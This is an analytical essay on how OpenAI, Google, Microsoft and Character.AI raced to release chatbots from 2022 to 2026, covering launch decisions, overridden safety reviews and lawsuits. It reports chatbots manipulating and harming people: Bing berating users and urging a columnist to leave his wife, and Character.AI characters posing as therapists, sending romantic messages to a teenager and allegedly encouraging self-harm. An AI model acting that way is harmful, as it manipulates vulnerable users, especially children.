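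Pichai has said that Google had no complete version of LaMDA trained in this way, so OpenAI had done more than Google in this respect, though it had done less to make its chatbot factually accurate. LaMDA could look things up, while OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible nonsense and that its reinforcement learning had no "source of truth" to check against. OpenAI also warned that ChatGPT would sometimes follow harmful instructions and that the filter would make mistakes. It did not say how often, which makes the announcement much less informative than Google's paper on LaMDA or OpenAI's own reports on GPT-2.

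OpenAI had only about 375 employees in early 2023, not counting the contractors who helped train and test its models, and it was running a service with more than 30 million users. It did have experience with the public, having released the image generator DALL-E 2 earlier in 2022. DALL-E 2 had many safeguards, which according to Roose had prevented trouble. Altman and some other executives had found them heavy-handed, and OpenAI gave ChatGPT more freedom to discuss politics, sex and religion.

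OpenAI's board, which was supposed to oversee the company on behalf of a nonprofit, had no warning of the launch. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," former director Helen Toner said on a podcast in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). She said the same under oath in May 2026, in co-founder Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She also said the methods of OpenAI's internal safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in The Verge. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the entire board had voiced "extreme concern" about the lack of notice.

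Neither witness was neutral. Toner had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Musk's lawyers were representing Zilis. Asked in court whether he had misled people in business, Altman answered "I do not think so", according to DW. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but they concerned OpenAI's turn towards profit, so the dismissal does not show whether the directors should have heard about ChatGPT. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, made a more serious allegation at the trial. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) recounts her testimony that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. Her account reflects badly on the company's procedures, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT skipped a review.

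Altman considered the launch urgent enough to demand it in two weeks, which makes it harder to believe that the board wasn't told because nobody thought it needed to know. Still, that may be the reason, since OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and some of its own staff expected little of it.

OpenAI was not reckless in building its chatbot, and its training method was probably ahead of Google's. The launch is harder to defend, because OpenAI set the date out of fear of a rival and its directors had no chance to ask whether two weeks was enough. Anthropic, whose model was about the same age, took most of a year to launch.

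### Learning from a release

OpenAI had a principled argument for launching early, which it calls iterative deployment. A developer can't foresee everything people will do with a system, so it should release one while the stakes are fairly low and apply what it learns from the problems to the next, more capable one. OpenAI wrote in the launch announcement that lessons from earlier releases, such as GPT-3, had shaped ChatGPT's safeguards. It asked users to report harmful answers and mistakes by the filter, and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for good reports. OpenAI has also argued that gradual releases give society time to adapt.

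Part of this held up well. Users soon found ways around some of ChatGPT's safety features, and a company wants to know about such weaknesses before it releases a stronger model. Teachers and officials also began arguing about chatbots several months before OpenAI released GPT-4.

But the argument supports releases that stay small enough to learn from safely, and ChatGPT did not stay small. Some school districts, including New York City's, banned it within about two months. Altman was worried enough about the hype to ask OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to delete a tweet saying the service had reached two million users. A waiting list would have limited the number of users and still produced plenty of feedback, but it would have done less to put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

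The argument also leaves out competitors, and Toner, Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels criticised OpenAI on this point. Their study *Decoding Intentions*, published by CSET in October 2023, examined how governments and companies can make their promises about AI believable. *Decoding Intentions* recommended costly signals, meaning statements or actions that harm the sender if it fails to follow through. It cited Anthropic as an example, arguing that the company had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT's release appeared to spur by delaying Claude until another company had released something similar. Anthropic had given up revenue, and they thought its example could encourage norms of responsible release. Toner was still on OpenAI's board when the study came out, a month before she and other directors dismissed Altman.

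The critics make the stronger case about competitors. Google declared a "code red" after ChatGPT's launch and sped up many of its own AI products, so OpenAI's experiment changed other companies' timetables as well as its own. The critics' argument about Anthropic is less convincing. A signal works only if its intended audience understands it, and the Reuters account, which appeared more than two years after their study, suggests that OpenAI's leaders heard about Claude and saw a competitor. Anthropic also had little to lose by backing down, since it had made no public promise to wait. It did give up revenue, which is good evidence that it was sincere, but this did nothing to slow OpenAI.

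There is little sign that Anthropic's example created a norm, either. Restricted releases did return in 2026, when leading companies began limiting access to their most capable models, but CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026), which summarises an article in TIME, attributes this to growing concern about misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Under pressure from the Trump administration, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in June 2026 only to organisations the US government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

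## How Microsoft and Google responded to ChatGPT

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within two weeks Google had abandoned much of the caution it had shown since Meena. Pichai decided to get a set of AI products ready immediately, and the whole company's agenda changed in nine days, according to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023). Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a powerful panel of executives, to drop its usual caution and follow orders.

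### The code red

Google's managers called the emergency a "code red". Pichai later said the phrase wasn't his, but Fortune (2023) noted that he didn't deny somebody had declared one. According to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*, he moved teams from other work to AI prototypes and products. He also called in the company's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had spent little time there since 2019. They reviewed the AI strategy and approved plans to add more chatbot features to Search, according to a January 2023 New York Times report carried by Deccan Herald. Google intended to unveil more than 20 products that year, many at its May conference.

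In the same fortnight, at the staff meeting where they defended Google's caution, Pichai and Jeff Dean also said that the company was "absolutely looking to get these things out into real products", according to CNBC's report as carried by TechYes (2022). The dates are too close to show whether they spoke before or after Google decided to hurry, but their defence of caution was a very poor guide to the next few months.

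The US Justice Department, which was suing Google for monopolising search, later argued that Google stopped hesitating once Microsoft had publicised its deal with OpenAI and begun building ChatGPT into its search engine, Bing (Fortune, 2023). The department had an interest in showing that Google acts only when it has competition, and its dates are a little off, because the code red came in December and Microsoft did not unveil its new Bing until February. On either account, a rival's product ended the delay, since Google's chatbot can't have become much safer in nine days.

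A slide presentation seen by the Times shows that Google was willing to relax its standards outside Search. It listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's main risks, all of which could expose the company to lawsuits. For the planned demonstration of a chatbot in Search, Google still gave priority to getting facts right, ensuring safety and removing misinformation. For other products, it would try to curb hateful, dangerous or false output rather than prevent it. Google was still protecting Search, its most trusted product, as a company worried about its reputation would.

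### Two bad launches in February

Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023, before the public could use it. The next day, Microsoft (2023) launched a preview of a new Bing that could search, chat and write.

Google was embarrassed first, when its chatbot Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope in promotional material with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. An older telescope had taken it. According to Tercek in *The AI Arms Race intensifies the bizarre dynamics*, Alphabet's shares fell 9% in a day, erasing $100 billion of its market value, while Microsoft's rose 3%.

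Alphabet probably lost $100 billion in market value at least partly because investors thought Google was behind Microsoft. They had seen both companies' plans that week, and a silly answer about a telescope was a reason to buy Microsoft shares only if they expected Google to lose business to Microsoft. The $100 billion is about a third of Alphabet's 2022 revenue and far more than the worked example assumed a scandal would cost, but it probably overstates the cost of the reputational failure. If investors did think Google was behind, they sold its shares at least as much because it was slow as because it was careless, which gave its managers another reason to hurry.

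Bing's chatbot failed in stranger ways, turning hostile toward some early users in long conversations. Newman's *Microsoft Responds to Feedback About Creepy AI* quotes an exchange in which it told one of them, "You have tried to deceive me, confuse me, and annoy me", and insisted, "I have been a good Bing". In a two-hour conversation with the columnist Kevin Roose, it wrote that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

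Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post about its chatbot's first week, that in sessions of 15 or more questions people could provoke Bing into answers outside its "designed tone". Very long sessions could also confuse the model about which question it was answering. Microsoft admitted that it had not fully foreseen people using the chatbot for "social entertainment".

Microsoft then capped chats at five turns per conversation and 50 turns a day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said in its notice that most people found their answer within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so the cap did the company little harm. Within days it raised the limits to six turns per conversation and 60 a day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. In March it raised them again, to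 ten and 120, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* reported that Bing had reached 100 million daily users.

A supporter of early release could call this a success, because Microsoft gave a limited group access, found a fault, restricted the product in the same month and then gradually relaxed the restriction. However, Microsoft had tested the chatbot in secret before February, and Willison's *Notes from Bing Chat* records that on 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India complained on a public forum that it was misbehaving. It is unknown whether anyone responsible for Bing read the complaint, but after the Tay affair Microsoft should have been looking for such complaints.

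### How Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections

In December 2022 Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, told the group upholding the company's AI principles that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. Among Google's readiness scores for products, she said child safety would still need to be 100 percent, but a product might launch with "80, 85 percent, or something" on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, instead of 99. Her remarks appear in Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and 18 current and former workers. Outsiders can't tell how much more bias the lower fairness score would allow without knowing how Google calculated it.

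Google also wanted faster reviews. It proposed a "green lane" to shorten the process of assessing and reducing potential harms, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported, and looked for ways to let the teams developing AI conduct their own reviews. Walker told the review council that releasing AI was now the company's priority. Gennai told her staff that he had said, "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." The New York Times reviewed a recording of her account for an April 2023 article, which Communications Today reprinted as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Some of the executives answered that they would maintain safety standards.

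When Google asked employees to try Bard before its release, one called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers on scuba diving would probably get someone seriously hurt or killed. In February an employee posted, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch". Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed.

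In March two reviewers from Gennai's team recommended that Google block Bard's release. People familiar with the matter told the Times that Gennai removed the recommendation from their document and played down the risks. Gennai replied that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. She told Bloomberg that the decision wasn't solely hers, since she had passed the analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers.

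Gennai's defence is only partly convincing. According to Google's outline of its review process, reviewers decide whether to pursue an application, and a council of senior executives decides cases that might affect several products. The outline is a summary, and Google may have handled experiments differently. The leaders were probably entitled to make the final decision on Bard. But they could only weigh the reviewers' objection if they knew about it, and neither Gennai nor Google has said that they did. Fox Business' *Former Google employee* later reported the same allegation from an unnamed former employee, who may well be one of the people who had already spoken to the newspapers.

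Google released Bard to some users on 21 March and dropped the waiting list in May. The company said it had started with a limited experiment because of the internal debates, and a spokesman said responsible AI remained a top priority. But the responsible AI team had lost at least three members in January's layoffs, including its head of governance and programmes. Some employees thought that Google had tested Bard enough and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

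According to Bloomberg's sources, Google's leaders had decided that the public might forgive a product's failings if they called it an experiment. OpenAI had called ChatGPT a research preview, and the public had been forgiving. But such a label protects the company's reputation better than it protects users, because bad advice about scuba diving is just as dangerous to follow when it comes from an experiment. This helps explain how reviewers worried about harm could still object after executives worried about reputation were satisfied.

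Google's system of checks had not been strong even before ChatGPT. Two employees told Bloomberg that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary, with exceptions such as research papers, some cloud business and work in sensitive areas like biometrics. Timnit Gebru said that people who warned of harms at Google had never had power and were lucky to be invited to a meeting. Google had held back mainly because its executives did not want a scandal, so they could stop holding back once they feared something else more.

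Bard reached its first users 111 days after ChatGPT's launch. If Pichai's guess is right that Google would otherwise have shipped a chatbot around August 2023, OpenAI brought Google's launch forward by about five months. Google could have spent those months fixing the faults its reviewers had found.

### Why Microsoft was willing to go first

Microsoft had started to hurry before ChatGPT existed. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. In the summer of 2022, he tried OpenAI's newest model, decided the technology was ready and pushed every product team to adopt it. This affects how much time Google's caution could have gained. Microsoft was already testing a chatbot on the public that November and would probably have launched it some time in 2023 even if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, although ChatGPT's success may have brought the date forward.

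Microsoft had less to lose in search than Google, which could explain why it was less cautious. The two companies were about equally large and well known, and Microsoft had more reason to fear a chatbot after Tay. Mollman (2023) described Bing as "a distant second" to Google, whose search business brought in $149 billion a year. If wrong answers drove people away from Bing, Microsoft would lose a small business, but it would gain if the chatbot attracted even a few of Google's users. Dexter Thillien, an analyst quoted by Fortune, pointed out that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine", whereas Microsoft sold workplace software in which a language model could draft a sales pitch or a slide show for the user to correct.

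The contrast suggests that caution depends less on a company's size than on how much it could lose in the market where it launches. Microsoft was almost a new entrant in search. But this is only one pair of companies, and they differed in other ways. Microsoft could use OpenAI's best model, had a financial stake in OpenAI's success, and by February had watched the public tolerate ChatGPT's mistakes for two months. The comparison also doesn't separate fear for reputation from fear for existing sales, because Microsoft had little reputation or revenue to protect in search.

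Microsoft staff had raised similar objections about ten months before Google's reviewers tried to stop Bard. Ethicists and other employees wrote that the technology behind Microsoft's planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and degrade critical thinking. Three people involved told the Times that ethics experts couldn't get answers about the data OpenAI had used. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said key people had access to the data and that linking the chatbot to search results had made it more accurate.

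Microsoft was also breaking up Ethics and Society, one of its largest technology ethics teams. It moved most of the members to other groups in October 2022 and laid off the rest in mid-March, five weeks after the Bing launch. Crampton said that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. Also in March, Sam Schillace, a technology executive, told colleagues in an email that it was an "absolutely fatal error" at that moment "to worry about things that can be fixed later". A company can fix Bing's turn limits later, but it can't do the same for a user's reliance on false medical advice.

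Once Microsoft had moved, Google's large share of search, previously a reason to wait, became a reason to act. In January 2023, Gebru had said she thought Google had been slow because it lacked a business incentive to risk its reputation, and that it might now see a threat to its core business and decide to take the risk. In April the Times reported that Samsung was considering replacing Google with Bing as the default search engine on its phones. Fortune put the contract at $3 billion a year, about 1% of Alphabet's 2022 revenue. Google had already released Bard, so the news can't have caused the launch, but it shows that executives had reason to worry that waiting could lose them business.

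### What OpenAI did about accelerating its rivals

OpenAI released GPT-4, the model it had been preparing when it rushed out ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023, a week before Google released Bard. In the *GPT-4 System Card*, a long safety report published with the model, OpenAI worried that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring forward the arrival of more powerful AI. It called this danger acceleration risk.

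To study the risk, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changing the launch date, the publicity and the way it sold the model would affect concrete signs of acceleration. They predicted that a further six months' delay would reduce acceleration, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3 had received.

OpenAI said the risk was one reason it had spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before the launch. After this work, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to respond to requests for disallowed content, though OpenAI warned that it could still behave badly. OpenAI did not wait the further six months and gave no reason in the report. It had planned all along to release GPT-4 in early 2023, so the forecasters don't seem to have changed the date.

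OpenAI was more candid about publicity, saying it had learned from "recent deployments" that a quiet launch may do little to prevent acceleration when people can easily try a striking new capability. It must have meant ChatGPT, since that quiet launch had set off Google's code red within weeks.

The arrangement with Microsoft also undercut the six months of work. When GPT-4 came out, Microsoft confirmed that the new Bing had been running on an early version of it for five weeks. People therefore first used GPT-4 in a product that berated some of them, while OpenAI was still preparing its own release. A developer that wants to avoid a race has to control its partners' launch dates as well as its own, and OpenAI either could not or chose not to do that with Microsoft, its largest investor.

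OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing advice that it then did not follow, since few companies would. It is hard to say what holding back GPT-4 for another six months would have achieved, because Google and Microsoft were already racing by then. A delay might have slowed the next round of competition, but it couldn't have undone the first.

### How long OpenAI's lead lasted

Schillace justified the hurry in his email by saying that whoever launches first wins in the long run "just because they got started first", and that a few weeks can make the difference. Four years after ChatGPT's launch, the figures fit his claim for OpenAI but not for Microsoft.

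ChatGPT is still the most popular chatbot. It had 1.2 billion weekly users in early November 2026, 200 million more than two months earlier, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), which summarises an interview OpenAI's Adam Fry gave to the newsletter Big Technology. Google's chatbot, now called Gemini, passed a billion monthly users on 11 August. The Next Web's *Gemini has a billion monthly users* noted that ChatGPT had reached that mark ten weeks earlier, and that weekly figures are a harder test because monthly ones include people who open the app only once. Google has not published a weekly figure. In late October, Alphabet said only that Gemini had more than a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*).

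ChatGPT also leads in estimates of market share, by a margin that depends on the measure. In Similarweb data reported by 林 (2026) in *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半*, ChatGPT received 55.7% of visits to generative AI websites in October 2026, against 24.2% for Gemini and 11.5% for Claude. Gemini's share was up from 13.6% a year earlier but down from a peak of about 27.8% around May. These figures exclude mobile apps, where Google's Android phones help Gemini. Rijo cites Comscore estimates that ChatGPT's share of US prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%, though Comscore did not disclose how many people it tracked.

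Google took about three years to match OpenAI's models. The best evidence is a memo from Sam Altman, who had no reason to flatter Google. He sent it in December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3, and declared a "code red" of his own. Fortune (2025) reported that he promised a new model within a week that would beat Gemini 3 in internal tests, so he evidently regarded Gemini 3 as the model to beat. The lead has remained unsettled since then. Google delayed its next Pro model in mid-2026 after the model's coding fell short of internal targets, but in October its Gemini 4 Carbon topped one index of AI models.

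OpenAI's lead in users has thus outlasted its lead in technology by at least a year. Likely reasons include habit and the ChatGPT name, both of which OpenAI owes partly to going first. But being early was not enough for others. Meta released BlenderBot before ChatGPT and gained nothing from it. Microsoft launched its chatbot six weeks before Google, yet at the end of May 2026 it had less than 5% of the app market, as did every other assistant except ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to Sensor Tower figures that 林 also reports. Anthropic gave up its chance to go first, but Claude's share of web visits still rose fivefold in the year to October 2026.

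Google's late start did not shut it out of the market, partly because it could put Gemini in front of people who already used Android, Chrome and Search. That doesn't explain the more than 100 million people who use Gemini on Apple's devices, where Google has no such advantage. ChatGPT also hasn't destroyed the search business that Google was anxious to protect. It handles about a fifth as many searches as Google, even by OpenAI's generous definition, which counts any request that people would once have taken to a search engine.

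This makes the rush of early 2023 look less necessary than it seemed at the time. Google released Bard over its reviewers' objections and still took until late 2025 to catch up, so spending two more months on the chatbot would have added little to the delay. The best argument for the rush is that Google had collected too little public feedback before ChatGPT, and might have taken even longer to catch up if it had waited until its reviewers were satisfied.

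## Character.AI: the product Google would not release

On 16 September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT launched, two of LaMDA's creators, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, opened the chatbot website Character.AI to everyone. They had founded the company behind it, Character Technologies, the previous November, after leaving Google. Their chatbot was much less restricted than LaMDA, which Google was still offering only to small groups of people, for conversations about dogs. Google's refusals delayed the public release of this kind of chatbot only until its makers could leave and build another, which took them about ten months.

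In April 2023 an interviewer asked Shazeer why Google had not released LaMDA. He guessed that it was a matter of "how much you're risking versus how much you have to gain", as quoted in the Kentucky Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit against the company and its founders. He said a startup could move faster, so they decided to "launch as fast as we can". His reasoning is almost the same as in the worked example of a large firm and a startup, though he was guessing at other people's motives for waiting.

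### Entertainment for millions, including children

Character.AI users can create a character by giving it a name, a description and some sample dialogue. A language model then predicts what the character would say next. Users can also talk to characters that others have made. By August 2025 there were more than 100 million characters, including celebrities, historical figures and cartoon animals.

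Character.AI was selling entertainment, so factual mistakes mattered much less to it than to Google. But some characters called themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors, and Kentucky alleges that they gave children mental health advice.

The service grew quickly. In March 2023, when it had no revenue, investors led by the venture capital firm a16z put in $150 million and valued the company at $1 billion. The company launched a mobile app and a $9.99 monthly subscription in May. By late 2025 the Kentucky Attorney General's Office counted more than 20 million monthly users, who spent over 2 billion minutes a month chatting.

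That averages about 100 minutes a month per user, though a low average can include a small group of very heavy users. Megan Garcia (2025), whose son had used the service, told a Senate committee that companies had designed their chatbots to hook children, partly by encouraging long conversations.

Until late 2025, Character.AI accepted whatever birthdate users entered, so nobody knows how many of them were children. State attorneys general say that 2.1 million of its 21 million American accounts belong to minors, according to Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. If the count depends on stated ages, it misses every child who claimed to be an adult.

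### Safeguards at each stage

Shazeer did not present the launch as careful. In January 2023 he compared his company's work to chemistry in the days of alchemy, and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". The company did use filters and display notices that the characters were not real, but a character could undermine the notices by insisting that it was a person.

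Character.AI had few employees available to do more on safety. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) reports that about 100 employees attended a staff retreat in August 2024, shortly after the founders had left. With 20 million monthly users, the company had about 200,000 users for each of them. The equivalent figure for OpenAI in early 2023 was about 80,000. In October 2024 Character.AI announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety during the previous six months, at least a year and a half after launch. It had also begun directing users to a helpline when they typed certain phrases about suicide.

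The company announced its strictest safeguard a year later, on 29 October 2025. From late November it would no longer let people under 18 hold open-ended chats, and it was introducing technology to check ages. Minors could still use other features, including Stories, in which they set up scenarios between characters. Kentucky alleges that children could get round the age limit with a false birthdate. Researchers working with the television programme *60 Minutes* logged in with a fake age and clicked past a message offering help with suicidal thoughts, though possibly before the company had finished making the changes.

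Other companies' safeguards were also imperfect, but Character.AI took more than three years to stop children from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, even though it had known from the start that its product could say anything. Google's AI Test Kitchen was far more restrictive and did not offer romantic conversations.

### The death of Sewell Setzer and the lawsuits

Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, at 14. She sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google that October. According to Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, chatbot characters sent him romantic messages, and one urged him to stay "loyal" by not engaging with other women. When he wrote about suicide, the service did not activate meaningful safeguards and kept returning to the subject. He was talking to a character moments before his death.

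Garcia's lawyers argued that competition between companies had led to this. They wrote in the suit, published by the AI Incident Database as *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship*, that developers had launched systems without adequate safety features to gain "a competitive foothold in the market". Garcia also accused Character.AI of designing its chatbots to appeal to minors and manipulate them (Fortune, 2025).

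Two more families sued in Texas in December 2024, and in September 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old who had died in November 2023, sued in Colorado. *60 Minutes* reported that she had told the characters 55 times that she intended to kill herself, and that the app never alerted her parents or sought help. Another mother, who testified to the Senate as Doe (2025), said her son developed paranoia and daily panic attacks, lost 20 pounds and cut his arm in front of his siblings. She said that Character.AI chatbots had exposed him to sexual exploitation for months.

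The company declined to discuss pending cases. A spokeswoman said in March 2025 that it had added safety measures over the previous year, and it later told *60 Minutes* that it had always prioritised safety for all users. Complaints continued despite the new measures. Kentucky's suit, filed in January 2026, describes conversations from 2025 in which characters allegedly encouraged users to harm or starve themselves. These passages became public only in October 2026, when Oberoi (2026) reported in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* that he could not reproduce the behaviour in his own tests.

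In January 2026 the company, its founders and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and several others. They did not disclose the terms, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). No court therefore decided whether the chatbots had caused Setzer's death. The chat logs are good evidence of what the characters wrote to him, but not of what would have happened if he had never used the service.

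Kentucky also alleges that the founders knew their technology was dangerous because Google had refused to release it, and that they left despite warnings after the engineer Blake Lemoine called LaMDA sentient. The second allegation is wrong about the timing, since Lemoine went public in June 2022, seven months after they founded their company. They could still have taken the episode as a warning before they launched that September.

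The argument also assumes that Google refused because it feared harm. If Google mainly feared embarrassment, as Shazeer has said, the founders could learn less from its refusal about the danger to a lonely teenager. In public, Google's executives talked about offensive answers and made-up facts. A character might flatter a child for months in private without producing either.

### How Google got the founders back

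In August 2024, six months after Setzer's death and two months before his mother sued, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's technology. Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google with dozens of colleagues. Character.AI's chief lawyer, Dominic Perella, became interim chief executive and had to explain the company's future to the remaining employees. Fortune (2024) compared the arrangement with deals in which Microsoft and Amazon had absorbed the startups Inflection and Adept without buying them.

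Google thus benefited from a service it never had to release under its own name. It got back researchers it had wanted to keep, now with three more years of experience, while Character.AI remained responsible for the chatbot and its young users.

Garcia's lawyers alleged that Google had been involved much earlier, that it had contributed money, staff and technology to the chatbots, and that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". A Google spokesman, José Castañeda, replied that Google and Character.AI were "completely separate, unrelated companies", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Teen's Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025). He said Google had never helped design or manage Character.AI's models and had not used them in its products. Google also argued in court that it had "no role" in the boy's suicide.

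"Unrelated" is a strange word for a startup whose founders came from Google and returned to it in a $2.7 billion deal. But Google may well be right that it never ran the service, and Setzer died before the deal. If Google had not used the licensed technology in its products by March 2025, it was presumably paying mostly for the people. Google had said it was "particularly thrilled to welcome back Noam", in a statement reported by BTW Media.

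There is no sign that Google planned any of this. Pichai had asked both men to stay in 2021, and $2.7 billion is a lot to pay to rehire them if the aim was to outsource a risk. The arrangement also didn't fully protect Google's reputation. Google became a defendant and joined the settlement, and Dupré (2026) put Google first in the headline, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

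The effect on other researchers may matter more. Even if a company never releases a model, staff who leave take with them what they learned from building it. Shazeer left because Google would not launch the chatbot, and Google then paid heavily to have him back. By October 2026 he had moved again, to OpenAI. If a cautious employer rewards people for leaving to launch products elsewhere, more of them will be tempted to go, although few have Shazeer's bargaining power.

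### What became of the company

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court application quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it blamed high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". A scandal can destroy a startup, which ought to make startups careful. But *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also told the court its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems. The founders had also left two years earlier, though Kentucky is still suing them personally.

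Character.AI's auction in December raised about $52 million, roughly a twentieth of the company's 2023 valuation. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the chatbot service, at just over $32 million. The buyer, backed by the investment firm Octave Advisors, will continue to run the service. Forty-two attorneys general had moved to block a sale because the company's files contain children's private conversations, and the final terms exclude under-18 accounts and their associated data. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

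Disney won the rest with a bid of $20 million, which includes a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, and has said it will hire most of the staff. In 2025 Disney had ordered Character.AI to remove Disney characters because it said the chatbots were damaging its "reputation and goodwill". This is the second time that a large company with a reputation to protect is taking Character.AI's technology and staff while someone else runs the chatbots.

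### Companion chatbots at larger companies

Other large companies soon entered the business. Meta had made BlenderBot so safe that its chief scientist found it boring, but in September 2023, a year after Character.AI's debut, it launched chatbots with celebrity personas. In August 2025 Reuters revealed that Meta's internal guidelines had allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the guidelines were genuine and removed the passage after Reuters asked about it.

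This suggests that children might not have been safe even if Google had launched first. Meta had far more safety capacity than Character.AI and a much larger reputation to lose, and its staff had still written down that such conversations were acceptable. A LaMDA companion from Google might have been tamer, since Google was more cautious than Meta throughout this period, but Google's size alone would not have guaranteed that.

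Elon Musk's company xAI added a flirtatious anime companion called Ani to its chatbot Grok in July 2025. Character.AI had by then spent nine months facing lawsuits over a child's death, so xAI could hardly claim not to know the risk. But xAI was a new entrant, so its decision doesn't show whether incumbents had become less cautious.

People can confide in ChatGPT as they would in a companion, though OpenAI does not sell it mainly as one. OpenAI and Meta face allegations similar to those against Character.AI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has also sued OpenAI, and that courts have rejected attempts to defend chatbots with Section 230, the American law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

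Google now faces a similar accusation over its own chatbot, Gemini. A lawsuit reported in Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) alleges that Gemini helped a 13-year-old girl plan her suicide. The claim is untested, and Gemini has so many users that Google could face such suits even if its safeguards were much better than Character.AI's.

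## Image generation and face recognition: two capabilities that large firms withheld

In August 2022, three months after Google described an image generator and declined to release it, a startup called Stability AI published another that anybody could copy. Google could pay to rehire the people who had launched its kind of chatbot elsewhere, but it had no similar remedy for image generators.

Large companies have withheld face recognition for much longer. By 2011 Google had built a tool for identifying people from photographs and had stopped work on it. No large American technology company has yet offered the public a way to identify strangers by their faces, though much smaller companies have.

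### Imagen and DALL·E 2

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description. Google announced its diffusion model, Imagen, in May 2022. It makes a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, which two further models enlarge to 1,024 by 1,024.

Imagen's pictures were realistic enough that poor quality was not an obvious reason to hold it back. In *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding*, Saharia, Chan and colleagues (2022) asked people which looked more realistic, Imagen's picture or the original image with the same caption. People chose Imagen's 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. The figure rose to 43.9% when the researchers left out pictures of people, which Imagen drew less well. In a separate test, people preferred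 Imagen to DALL·E 2, OpenAI's then-new generator.

Google released neither Imagen's code nor a public demo. Saharia and colleagues gave two main reasons: people could use such a model for harassment and misinformation, and the training data was bad. Part of it came from LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images in which an outside audit had found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. Google's own small tests suggested that Imagen tended to draw people with lighter skin and to match professions to Western gender stereotypes. The researchers warned other developers not to build such models into products without paying close attention to the training data.

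All of these reasons concern harm to other people, and the researchers did not mention Google's reputation. As with LaMDA, concern about harm is hard to separate from fear of embarrassment. But Google did not sell pictures, so it was not protecting existing sales.

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in stages, starting in the spring of 2022 with about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. On 18 May it said it would admit up to 1,000 people a week from its waiting list (Jang, 2022, *DALL·E 2 research preview update*). It also asked early users not to share realistic pictures that included faces.

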